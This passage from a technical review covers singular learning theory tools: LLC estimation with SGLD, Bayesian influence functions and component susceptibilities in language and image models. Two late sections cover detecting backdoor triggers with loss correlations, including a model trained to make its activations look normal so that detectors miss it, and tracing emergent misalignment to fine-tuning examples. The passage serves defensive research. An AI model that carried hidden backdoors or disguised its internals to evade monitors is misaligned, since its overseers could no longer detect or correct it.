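Elliott and Murfet recall that a system's mean energy is minus the derivative of log Z with respect to the inverse temperature. Here nβ plays the part of the inverse temperature, so the mean excess loss is λ/(nβ). Rearranging gives the estimator

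λ ≈ nβ(⟨L⟩ − L(w₀))

For L = w², the posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ), which is also the average loss, so the estimator gives 1/2. For L = w⁴, integration by parts gives an average loss of 1/(4nβ), so the estimator gives 1/4.

With T = 1/(nβ), the mean excess loss is λT, so the LLC λ is a heat capacity, the rate at which energy rises with temperature. Under equipartition every direction is quadratic and contributes T/2 to the mean excess loss, whereas a quartic direction contributes T/4. Differentiating log Z again shows that (nβ)²Var(L) also equals λ, so one could measure the LLC from the fluctuations of the loss instead of its average. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) treats the number of examples as the inverse temperature and obtains the heat capacity from how fast the test loss falls as data are added. *Learning Capacity* (2023) uses the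 same quantity to measure a model's effective dimension.

Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n. At this temperature n⟨L⟩ equals nL(w₀) + λ log n, which to leading order is the free energy of the basin around w₀. This quantity is a local form of Watanabe's criterion WBIC, which *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) connects to WAIC. The ordinary posterior favours the basin with the lowest free energy, so it trades accuracy against complexity. For example, if one solution has a λ that is 10 lower than another's but a loss that is 0.001 higher, the posterior favours the simpler solution until 0.001n exceeds 10 log n, at about 117,000 examples.

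Smoothly changing coordinates in weight space leaves the LLC unchanged. This avoids Dinh's objection to flatness, since the weights u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 have the same LLC despite their different curvatures. But finite estimates do depend on scale. For a single weight with curvature a, the localized posterior gives

½ · nβa/(nβa + γ)

With a = 4, nβ = 100 and γ = 100, this is 0.4 instead of 0.5. Directions with curvature far below γ/(nβ) contribute almost nothing.

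A low LLC also does not guarantee that the function is simple. Lau and colleagues construct a model with output w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 for the identity and only 1/16 for the lookup table. They consider the example contrived and hope that real networks behave differently.

### Tests on trained networks

Deep linear networks again provide the best check because their coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues generated several hundred random networks of this kind, with roughly 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and the SGLD estimates were accurate across this range. The estimates remained accurate when SGD had to find the minimum first. The true coefficient tends to fall as these networks get deeper, even though the number of parameters rises.

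For other networks the true LLC is unknown, so estimates can only be compared with each other. When Lau and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Training loss could not distinguish most of the runs because it reached zero in them.

The settings suggest a less novel interpretation. Each chain took 2,500 or 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷, enough for the noise to move a weight by about 0.02. In that time, a chain could settle only in directions with a curvature above about 1, so the estimate was probably close to a count of steep directions. SGD at high learning rates cannot stay in sharp minima because it is unstable there, which could explain much of the pattern.

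Jesse Hoogland and others also used changes in the estimated LLC to divide the training of small transformers into stages, which coincided with changes in what the models could do, including the appearance of in-context learning. The in-context regression transformers mentioned earlier went through a similar change. They first behaved like ridge regression, a general solution, and later switched to a more complex solution that fitted their training tasks better. We would expect this order from the tradeoff between loss and complexity if longer training acts like more data.

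Einar Urdshals and others have since extended LLC estimates to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, in a study of how far these models can be compressed. The true coefficient isn't known for models of this size, so the estimates have to be checked in a different way.

### Curvature and causal effect in Pythia-1B

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) compared the geometry of a language model's components with what they do. They used the 154 public training checkpoints of Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs (the blocks that process each token separately). The task was to close nested brackets with the right type of bracket. The final model's top prediction was right 59.5% of the time, and most of its errors were new opening brackets, which were usually legal.

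They first used interventions alone to identify 26 of the 144 components as the circuit for this task. Removing the signal that encodes the currently open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random signals of the same dimension left it near 60%.

They then measured each component's total curvature, which is the trace of the curvature matrix for changes in the model's predictions. They defined its causal effect as the change in those predictions when they set the component's output to zero. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in total curvature and changes in causal effect had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, controlling for loss, weight size and training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of components.

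However, each component's curvature followed the typical causal effect across the model almost as closely as its own:

| Measure of a component | Correlation with its own causal effect | Correlation with the median effect across components |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Soft count of steep directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature along the scale of its output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature therefore mainly shows when the whole model is changing, and is little help in identifying which component is responsible. One reason is that a component's curvature depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues attributed only 21% of the changes in a component's curvature to its own weights, and the rest to the layers before and after it. The correlation of 0.97 is unsurprising, because setting an output to zero is a large version of scaling it down slightly.

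The count of steep directions is the measure closest to the LLC. It correlated fairly well with causal changes outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, which raises the curvature but not the count.

At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) gave a similar order to ranking them by causal effect, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. Measuring displacements in the raw weights instead of relative to their typical size, and with a different spread, raised these correlations to 0.86 and 0.56, respectively. The result depends heavily on coordinates and scale, although the theoretical LLC does not.

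The estimates also captured little beyond curvature. In the region where predictions barely changed, quartic terms typically contributed about 0.03% of the estimate, partly because the region was small and quartic terms shrink faster than quadratic ones as displacements get smaller. The count never levelled off as the inverse temperature rose. At the high end, each tenfold increase in inverse temperature multiplied the count by a factor that grew from about four to more than eight, so the measurements do not identify a single value as a component's LLC.

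### Where SGLD samples go

Ji and colleagues had to confine their samples to this region because ordinary SGLD left it. They tried standard settings (γ = 100, nβ = 636 and 160 steps of size 10⁻⁵) on five components and the full model at four checkpoints, with two chains each. None of the 48 chains ended inside the region, and the weights typically moved by about three times their usual size. In at least 21 of the 24 cases, the LLC estimate was negative, which a true LLC cannot be. The gradient steps had fine-tuned the model on the small set of test strings, so its loss fell below the starting value. Raising γ to a million kept every chain inside, but the pull towards the centre then outweighed the loss so strongly that the samples reflected only the prior.

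A better sampler alone would not solve this problem. The mean excess loss is λ/(nβ), so at nβ = 636, λ must be below about 13 to keep the loss excess under 0.02. That corresponds to roughly 25 steep directions, which is probably far too few for components with at least two million weights. A larger nβ would keep the posterior closer to the trained network, but Ji and colleagues found that the steepest directions then require such small steps that the chains explore the other directions too slowly.

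Samples that move too far can also make an LLC curve misleading. In a sweep with nβ = 1.77, samples around the final full model had an average loss of 10.6, compared with 1.4 for the model itself and 10.8 for guessing uniformly among all tokens. If the samples always reach about the same high loss, the estimate rises whenever the trained model's loss falls. Across all checkpoints, the estimate had a correlation of about 0.99 with the negative loss. A rise in the LLC during training is therefore weak evidence of a new stage unless one also knows how far the samples moved.

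Smaller networks also require careful tuning of the sampler. Lau and colleagues warn that step sizes that are too small cause underestimates, while larger ones can cause overestimates or make the chain diverge. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also reports that SGLD needed tuning to be numerically stable.

### SGD and the posterior

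The main objection to these methods is that people train networks with SGD rather than sampling them from a posterior. This matters less for the LLC itself, which describes the loss around a network however it was trained, than for the claims that a low LLC means better generalization and that training favours a low LLC. Lau and colleagues note that theory establishes the LLC's role in what a model tends to learn only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that this role extends to SGD.

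Two experiments suggest that the volume of weight space that produces a solution matters more than the path SGD takes to it. In 2021 Chris Mingard and others trained small classifiers many thousands of times and found that how often SGD arrived at each pattern of test predictions correlated strongly with the pattern's estimated posterior probability. In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and others guessed weights at random until a network fitted a very small training set, and found that such networks generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent.

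Other evidence shows that the path SGD takes matters too. In 2024 Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein also compared SGD with random guessing on small training sets, and found that widening a network improved generalization because of SGD's bias. In the residual networks of Lau and colleagues, the LLC estimates varied with the learning rate and batch size. The posterior depends on neither, so SGD cannot have been sampling the same posterior at every setting.

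The cold-posterior effect also raises doubt about whether the ordinary posterior is a good target. In 2020 Florian Wenzel and others found that averaging over the posterior at β = 1 gave worse predictions than a single network trained by SGD. Cooling the posterior by raising β well above 1 improved the predictions.

Watanabe's theory does not predict this for a model that can represent the truth. For large n, the average test error is

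[(λ − ν)/β + ν]/n

where ν is half the average of βV. In regular models λ equals ν, so β makes no difference. In the network with 18 weights, λ was about 5.6 and ν about 7.9 at β = 1. Differentiating the formula shows that raising β by 10% should increase the test error by about 4%. The cold-posterior effect therefore suggests that the likelihood, the prior or the sampling is wrong in deep networks.

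Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2020 that the problem lies in the likelihood, because benchmark datasets contain mostly images on which human labellers agree, so the labels are less noisy than the model assumes. Similarly, if the points in the Gaussian example had variance 0.25 while the model assumed 1, the posterior for the mean would be twice as wide as it should be, and setting β = 4 would correct it.

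In 2021 Pavel Izmailov and others used hundreds of processors to sample posteriors much more accurately. They found that β = 1 worked well and beat SGD on ordinary test data, though not on corrupted images. They attributed most of the cold-posterior effect to data augmentation (training on altered copies of images). But in 2022 Seth Nabarro and others found that the effect persisted when they built augmentation into the likelihood properly, so its cause remains disputed.

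For large datasets, the LLC λ does not depend on the inverse temperature β, which is why Lau and colleagues can estimate it at β = 1/log n, about 0.09 for 50,000 examples. The functional variance and posterior covariances in general do depend on β, so a response calculated from such a covariance needs a temperature that matches real training.

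## The influence of a training example as a posterior covariance

Influence functions estimate how a trained network would change if one training example counted slightly more than the others. The estimate requires only a single trained network, whereas retraining would take a separate run for every example. Researchers use influence functions to trace a model's behavior back to its training data, a task called data attribution.

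The classical influence function treats training as a search for a minimum. Give example i a weight βᵢ, normally 1, and let w* be the weights that minimize the sum of all the βₖℓₖ(w). At w* the weighted gradients add up to zero. Raising βᵢ slightly adds a little more of the gradient ∇ℓᵢ, and w* moves until the curvature cancels it, so dw*/dβᵢ = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where H is the curvature matrix of the summed loss. An observable φ, such as the loss on a test question, then changes at the rate

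dφ/dβᵢ = −∇φ·H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

Removing the example lowers βᵢ from 1 to 0, so the predicted effect of removal is minus this rate. In the earlier example of estimating a mean from 100 points, the loss on each point is (w − xᵢ)²/2 plus a constant, so H is 100. For a point 2 units above the mean, the formula predicts that removal lowers the estimate by 0.02. The exact decrease is 2/99, or about 0.0202.

Inverting H causes two problems in neural networks. In directions where the loss is flat, the curvature is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant γ to the curvature in every direction. H is also enormous, with about 4 trillion entries for a network of 2 million weights. EK-FAC reduces the size by treating each layer separately and building its curvature matrix from two much smaller ones. GradSim, the crudest method, ignores curvature and compares only the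 gradients of the two examples.

### Replacing the inverse with a covariance

The Bayesian influence function asks how the posterior average of φ changes, instead of its value at one minimum. Extra weight on example i is a push with F = −ℓᵢ, so for the ordinary posterior the fluctuation–response identity gives

d⟨φ⟩/dβᵢ = −Cov(φ, ℓᵢ)

If parameters that do well on example i also tend to do well on the test question, giving the example more weight lowers the loss on the question. The covariance formula doesn't require inverting the Hessian, and it still works where the loss is flat, provided the posterior is well defined. Elliott and Murfet treat this influence as the susceptibility whose observable is the loss on a single example.

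The idea comes from research on how sensitive Bayesian conclusions are to their assumptions. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, state the general theorem and trace versions of it back to Diaconis and Freedman in 1986. A fast approximation to the posterior often gets averages right but variances wrong, so they used the theorem in reverse, measuring how the approximation's averages respond to small changes and computing the covariances from those responses. They called these "linear response" estimates, after the term in statistical mechanics.

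Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapted the formula to a single trained network by using the localized posterior and sampling it with SGLD. They also showed how it relates to the classical formula. In a non-singular model with plenty of data, the posterior is close to a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹. Expanding φ and ℓᵢ around the minimum then gives

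−Cov(φ, ℓᵢ) ≈ −∇φ·H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ − ½ Tr(H_φ H⁻¹ Hᵢ H⁻¹)

where H_φ and Hᵢ are the curvature matrices of φ and ℓᵢ. The first term is the classical influence function. It dominates for large datasets because H grows with the number of examples. For the localized posterior, H + γI replaces H, which gives the damped version.

In the example with 100 points, if two points are each 1 unit above the mean, the first term is −0.01 and the second is −0.00005. If one of the points is instead exactly at the mean, its gradient is zero and only the second term remains. Extra weight on that point doesn't move the minimum, but it narrows the posterior, which slightly lowers the average loss on every other point. A network trained to the exact minimum would not show this effect, so the higher-order terms are an advantage only if real training behaves somewhat like sampling from the posterior.

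### Tests against retraining

Kreer and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a residual network with about 2 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They then retrained it 100 times on random subsets of the images. To predict a retrained network's loss on a test image, each method added up the influences of the training images in that network's subset. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured losses.

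Over five repeats of the whole experiment, the Bayesian method matched EK-FAC to within the error bars on larger sets of training images and did slightly better on smaller ones. Both beat GradSim and TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients, although TRAK normally averages over several networks and used only one here.

The scores also varied substantially between repeats, with those of the Bayesian method, EK-FAC and GradSim rising and falling together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. The score may also be flawed because the formula, as written in the paper, ranks the test images within each retrained network. A method could then score well by identifying which images are hard for any network, without predicting the effect of changing the data.

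Temperature matters less here because a rank correlation ignores the overall scale of the predictions. Kreer and colleagues set nβ to 200 for 47,500 training images, which makes the posterior about 240 times hotter than the ordinary one. They also set γ to 10,000, so the pull towards the trained weights outweighs the loss in directions where the curvature of the average loss is below 50. In those directions, the leading term is close to GradSim's plain product of gradients. The Bayesian method still beat GradSim, so the directions of higher curvature or the higher-order terms probably contributed.

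The results were worse for language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-million-parameter Pythia model on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia passages. EK-FAC scored 0.221 and GradSim 0.198. The Bayesian method's best score, after a wide search over sampler settings, was 0.110. They attribute this low score to the sampler. The score fits that explanation, because localization was even stronger than in the image test, so accurate samples should have given results close to GradSim's. But they also sampled only the attention weights, so the method could not detect influence that passes through the rest of the network.

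Which method is faster depends on the size of the model and the number of questions. On ResNet-9, EK-FAC was about five times faster. On the largest Pythia model tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster for 400 training passages and 18 questions. EK-FAC spends most of its time preparing curvature matrices, which it can reuse, so it becomes competitive when there are many questions. The Bayesian method also gives influences between individual tokens with little extra computation. In Pythia-2.8B, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three". Retraining at this scale would have taken too much compute, so the comparison shows the method's speed but not its accuracy.

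### What influence functions predict when training stops early

Even an exact calculation of the damped formula can disagree with retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement into five parts. Three of them arise because the formula answers a different question:

- It describes a move from the trained weights, whereas retraining starts from scratch and may reach another minimum.
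- Damping keeps the weights close to where they were.
- Training usually stops before the minimum, so continuing without the example also changes the network simply by training it for longer.

The other two parts are true errors, which come from the first-order approximation and from inexact inversion of the matrix. The first three parts dominated in the networks they studied.

They then defined the quantity the formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the trained network, one raises the loss on the chosen example while penalizing changes to the network's predictions on the training data and to its weights. The penalty on changed predictions makes the current network the optimum by definition, so the PBRF excludes the effect of longer training.

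To compare the two, they deleted 20 random MNIST examples, one at a time, and correlated the predicted changes in test loss with the actual ones.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

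With only 20 deletions, chance typically produces correlations of about ±0.2, so most of the figures for retraining are hard to distinguish from zero. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. The PBRF is less helpful for deciding what to leave out of the next training run.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this interpretation when it applied influence functions to large language models. The localized Bayesian version solves less of the problem. It also stays near the trained weights, but it samples the real training loss, so at an unfinished checkpoint the samples drift towards lower loss. Scores from different checkpoints are also hard to compare. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) points out that classical scores describe different local problems at different checkpoints,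 and adds a Bayesian version to make its comparison of original and rewritten examples fairer.

Deleting a single example is a poor test in any case, because training is random and the effect of one example among thousands can easily be smaller than the difference between two runs on the same data. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore propose predicting how the whole distribution of trained networks changes when an example is removed. In a small regression problem, removing one example shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

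They also give a better reason to expect influence functions to work in deep learning. Giving an example slightly less weight throughout training shifts the network's parameters. Each step multiplies this shift by I − ηH_B, where η is the learning rate and H_B is the curvature of the mini-batch loss, and adds a small push whenever the batch contains the example. Near a minimum, the average shift levels off when the pushes balance the effect of the curvature, at the value given by the classical formula. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for long training without assuming that the loss is bowl-shaped. In a flat direction, however, the pushes accumulate for as long as training lasts, as in overparameterized regression.

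### Attribution in language-model pretraining

Removing a whole category of examples has a larger effect, which is easier to measure. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) parsed a corpus of up to 5.6 billion tokens and removed every sentence they could find that used a given grammatical construction. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without these sentences, and kept the test questions that only the model trained with them got right. For these questions, the removed sentences should be among the most influential.

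They ranked sentences by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. With the best method for each construction, the share of the top ten from the removed set was as high as 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", about 50% for two other constructions, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". Simple keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, but did worse than the best attribution method on two of the other constructions. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, did best on grammar, and GradSim was the weakest overall.

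Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the construction. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". A low share therefore does not always mean that the attribution is wrong. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studies such cases. Its main result, as reported by Sindlinger and colleagues, is that removing the most influential sentences that a grammatical filter had missed lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random.

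For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, the share was at most 35%. Most of the influential sentences in the Wikipedia-trained model mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects. But removing the sentences about known facts had lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points. The models could therefore often answer without them, and it is unclear which sentences a perfect method should have found. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once and did not test the Bayesian method.

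### Flagging inputs that a model handles unusually

Loss covariances can be useful even if they predict retraining poorly. If a network uses the same internal mechanisms for two inputs, its losses on them should rise and fall together as the weights fluctuate. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) uses these covariances to study how a network is organized, and Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use them to detect when a model produces an output in an abnormal way.

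Keenan and colleagues start from a small set of trusted inputs, which the model is known to handle normally. They sample weights around the trained network and record the loss on each trusted input. A new input comes without a correct answer, so they record the loss on the model's original answer instead. If this loss correlates only weakly with the losses on the trusted inputs, the method flags the new input. They prefer correlations to covariances because the losses on abnormal inputs tend to fluctuate more, which can inflate the covariance.

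They attribute the weak correlation to the geometry of the loss. A hidden mechanism that leaves normal behavior intact must depend mainly on directions in which the trusted loss is flat, since changes in steep directions would damage normal performance. The loss on normal inputs depends more on the steep directions. In the Gaussian approximation, fluctuations along different curvature directions are independent, so the two kinds of loss are only weakly correlated. The separation is only partial in real networks.

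Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger in the input switches on. On a standard benchmark of image models, their method did better on average than the existing defenses they compared it with. In language models, it separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly. It still worked on a model trained to make its internal activations look normal, although that training weakened detectors that rely on those activations. For the image benchmark, they picked the threshold that gave the best score, which a real user could not do without labelled examples. The language results do not depend on a threshold.

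Unfamiliar images and images altered to fool the network also stood out, so a flagged input is unlike the trusted set but not necessarily a sign of a problem. The method needs many passes through the model, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs already flagged by a monitor that needs less computation. Harmful behavior that arises by itself in training may be harder to detect than planted backdoors, because it could share many more internal mechanisms with normal behavior.

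### Finding the examples behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used attribution to estimate which examples cause it, and checked the estimates by retraining.

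They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Another model judged the fine-tuned model's answers to 44 general questions and rated about 45% of them misaligned. For each example, they estimated the influence on misaligned answers relative to aligned ones, removed a fifth of the data, and retrained 12 times with different random seeds.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
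|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard, a safety classifier | About 47% |

Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. When Paulo and colleagues split the data into tenths by influence and trained on each separately, the more influential tenths generally led to more misalignment. Misalignment was about 20 points higher with the top tenth than with a random tenth, and about 20 points lower with the bottom tenth.

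This is good evidence that attribution can predict the direction of a broad change in behavior, because it compares averages over many retrained models. But attribution offers only modest control, since the model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time when retrained without the most influential fifth of the examples. Part of the effect may be that some examples teach the narrow task more strongly, since training on only the least influential fifth reduced bad advice within the original domain from about 95% to just under 80%.

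Scores from one model worked less well when applied to another, and the rankings of two models were sometimes negatively correlated for career and education advice. Paulo and colleagues could not explain what makes an example influential, although confident and clearly wrong advice tended to rank higher. They used EK-FAC and gradient similarity, which performed almost equally well, so it is unclear whether posterior covariances would do better.

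The choice of observable may matter more than the choice of approximation. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks examples by their influence on traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and checks the ranking by retraining. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, it shows that influence on the loss for a test answer tends to pick out examples that share general concepts with the question, while an observable that measures the trait finds the relevant examples more directly.

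Excluding individual tokens from training has had a much larger effect. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) scored each token in the training responses by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability, which is simpler than computing an influence function and requires no gradients. They then fine-tuned new models without training on the high-scoring tokens. Emergent misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while excluding the same number of random tokens left it unchanged. In Llama, the high-scoring tokens were related more to how confidently a response expressed its flawed advice than to medical vocabulary, consistent with the pattern Paulo and colleagues found in whole examples.

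## Responses of model components to changes in the data

Influence functions estimate how a change in the data affects a model's outputs. The fluctuation–response identity can also describe how such a change affects one part of the network, such as an attention head (a unit that carries information between tokens in a transformer).

Elliott and Murfet introduce the idea by extending their magnet example, in which covariances showed which side of a wall a spin was on. In the second version, they closed off the edges of the grid and built a wall across its right half. This left an open region A on the left and two regions on the right, B above the wall and C below it, which each touch A but not each other. They placed two probe spins in each region and calculated each probe's covariance with the magnetization of every region.

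| Probe spin | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, upper half | 25–41 | 15 | 3 |
| In A, lower half | 25–41 | 4 | 13 |
| In B | 11–16 | 25–41 | 0–1 |
| In C | 11–16 | 0–1 | 25–41 |

This table, called a response matrix, shows that a barrier separates B from C, that A connects them, and roughly where in A each probe lies. Elliott and Murfet used an inverse temperature of 0.44, at which the first wall had been almost invisible. The second wall had no gap, and the closed edges left no way around it, so the best temperature depends on the structure one is looking for.

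One has to know the regions before building this matrix. In a neural network, the architecture defines them, but we do not know which patterns in the data each part handles.

### The susceptibility of an attention head

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) replaces regions with attention heads and probe spins with tokens in context. The observable for a head is the rise in the model's loss above its trained value when only that head's weights vary. The average of this observable, multiplied by nβ, is the head's local learning coefficient (LLC).

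The push gives slightly more weight to one token y following one context x. If K is the observable and f is the loss on that token minus the average loss, the per-token susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(K, f)

When the value is negative, changes to the head that damage the model also make y less likely. Baker and colleagues interpret this as expression, meaning that the head probably helps to predict y. They interpret a positive value as suppression, meaning that the head makes y less likely. The susceptibilities of one token across all heads form a vector, and stacking these vectors gives the response matrix. Averaging the per-token values over a dataset gives the response to adding more of that dataset.

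When all the weights vary, a sample never has every weight outside a given head at exactly its trained value, so Baker and colleagues ran one set of SGLD chains for each head, with only that head's weights moving, and another set with all the weights moving. This makes the method expensive for large models. They estimate a cost of about $2,000 for one checkpoint of Pythia-410M and $5,000 for one of Pythia-1.4B.

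### Induction heads in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer, trained on part of the Pile, a large text collection. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of various datasets, including code, patents, legal opinions and emails. They then used principal component analysis on each layer to find the main patterns in the response matrix.

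The first component was nearly the same for all heads and accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. Susceptibilities were mostly positive for word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, and negative for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to divide text into words.

The second component accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it is more informative about the heads because it separated the model's induction circuit from the others. This circuit completes repeated sequences, so if "the cat" appeared earlier, it raises the probability of "cat" after the next "the". Earlier work had identified three heads in the first layer and two in the second as parts of the circuit by using ablation, which removes a head's output and measures how much worse the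 model performs. The second component had positive loadings on these five heads and negative loadings on the other eleven. Picking three heads from the first layer and two from the second at random would give this match once in 1,568 tries. The component also contrasted induction patterns with word endings, and the circuit appeared in the same way in three more models trained from different random starts.

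A third component loaded on five heads. Earlier ablations had linked three of them to matching brackets, but the role of at least one of the other two is unclear, so this match is weaker.

The vectors also distinguish different uses of the same token. For one head, "to" in scientific papers had a positive susceptibility as an English word and a negative one inside a LaTeX command for an arrow.

### Why one pattern dominates

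The dominance of the first component may come largely from the way the estimate combines the two sets of samples. Written out, the estimate is

χ = −⟨K f⟩_head + ⟨K⟩_head ⟨f⟩_all

where the subscripts show which weights vary. Rearranging gives

χ = −Cov_head(K, f) + ⟨K⟩_head (⟨f⟩_all − ⟨f⟩_head)

The second term contains ⟨f⟩_all, which is the same for every head. Suppose f rises in proportion to the model's loss, at the same rate in both sets of samples. Then, by the earlier formulas for the mean and variance of the loss, the second term is larger than the first by a factor equal to the whole network's LLC minus the head's. If the two LLCs are 100 and 10, the factor is 90. The two terms also have opposite signs.

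Tokens whose predictions worsen more than average when all the weights vary would then have positive susceptibilities for nearly every head. We would expect these to be the tokens that the model normally predicts well, such as word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, and this is the observed pattern. A positive susceptibility therefore need not mean that a head makes a token harder to predict.

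Once the shared part is removed, a head's susceptibility is lowest for the tokens whose loss rises most when that head's own weights vary. This fits the induction result, and it seems reasonable to interpret negative values of these relative susceptibilities as expression.

Two other checks by Baker and colleagues did not support the interpretation of the sign. For two heads and two datasets, per-token susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the change in a token's loss after ablation. They present this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information, but it also means ablation does not confirm the token-level values. They also compared each head's average susceptibility for a token with the direct effect of the head's output weights on that token's score, and found a very weak relation whose direction varied between heads. If the shared part dominates the raw values, it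 could hide a real relation in both tests, and repeating them on relative susceptibilities would be more informative.

Baker and colleagues call the quality of the SGLD samples the main limitation and note that the effect of SGLD settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood. They found that the main components were stable across new sets of tokens, but this does not test the sampler.

### Changes during training

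Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same transformer through training in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They mapped the susceptibility vectors with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbours together when placing high-dimensional points on a plane. At step 900, the map was long and thin, with little separation between kinds of token. The first principal component accounted for 98.8% of the variance then and 95.2% at the end of training, so the share left for differences between heads roughly quadrupled.

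Induction patterns moved away from the other tokens as the induction circuit formed, which earlier work had found was complete by about step 17,500. Spacing tokens also split off into a separate group, which Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin" and interpret as a sign that the model counts spaces. They had not known of this structure beforehand, so it is a better example of discovery than the induction circuit. The fin is prominent partly because the tokenizer often makes a single space its own token.

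UMAP can distort large distances and make uneven data look evenly spread, so Wang and colleagues also plotted the average susceptibility of each kind of token. They found similar development in all four training runs.

Similar timing is weak evidence that two quantities are linked, because many quantities change together during training. In Pythia-1B, for example, Ji and colleagues found a median partial correlation of 0.46 across checkpoints between components' SGLD responses and a probe for the distance to an opening bracket. The median was only 0.02 when they compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints.

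### Clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for finer patterns in Pythia-14M. They measured the susceptibilities of 32 components to 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 datasets. They subtracted each token's average across components, which largely removes the shared pattern, and linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours in susceptibility. They then searched for groups of tokens with many internal links and few links to the rest.

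The search found 510 clusters. Some contain a single token in a particular role. For example, asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for formatting fall into separate clusters, as do opening and closing quotation marks. Other clusters combine different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject, or the digits 4 to 7 used as exponents. A language model labelled the clusters and people reviewed the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, one theme described more than 90% of the members.

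Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters through patterns in the data, which they call modes. Suppose three equally common contexts end in a full stop. A capitalized word always follows the first, a new line always follows the second, and either can follow the third with equal probability. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into independent patterns, gives two modes. The first is common to all three contexts, and the second contrasts capitalized words with new lines. The third context has no weight on the second mode.

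They show that a token's susceptibility vector is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of the model's responses to such modes, with weights that depend only on the data. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore have similar vectors, as do tokens that differ only in a mode to which the model does not respond.

They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many components that are each active only occasionally. For 259 of the 510 clusters, they found a feature that was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens. Most of these features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters. The features came from the larger Pythia-70M because none were available for Pythia-14M, so the agreement concerns patterns that both models respond to rather than the internal workings of one network.

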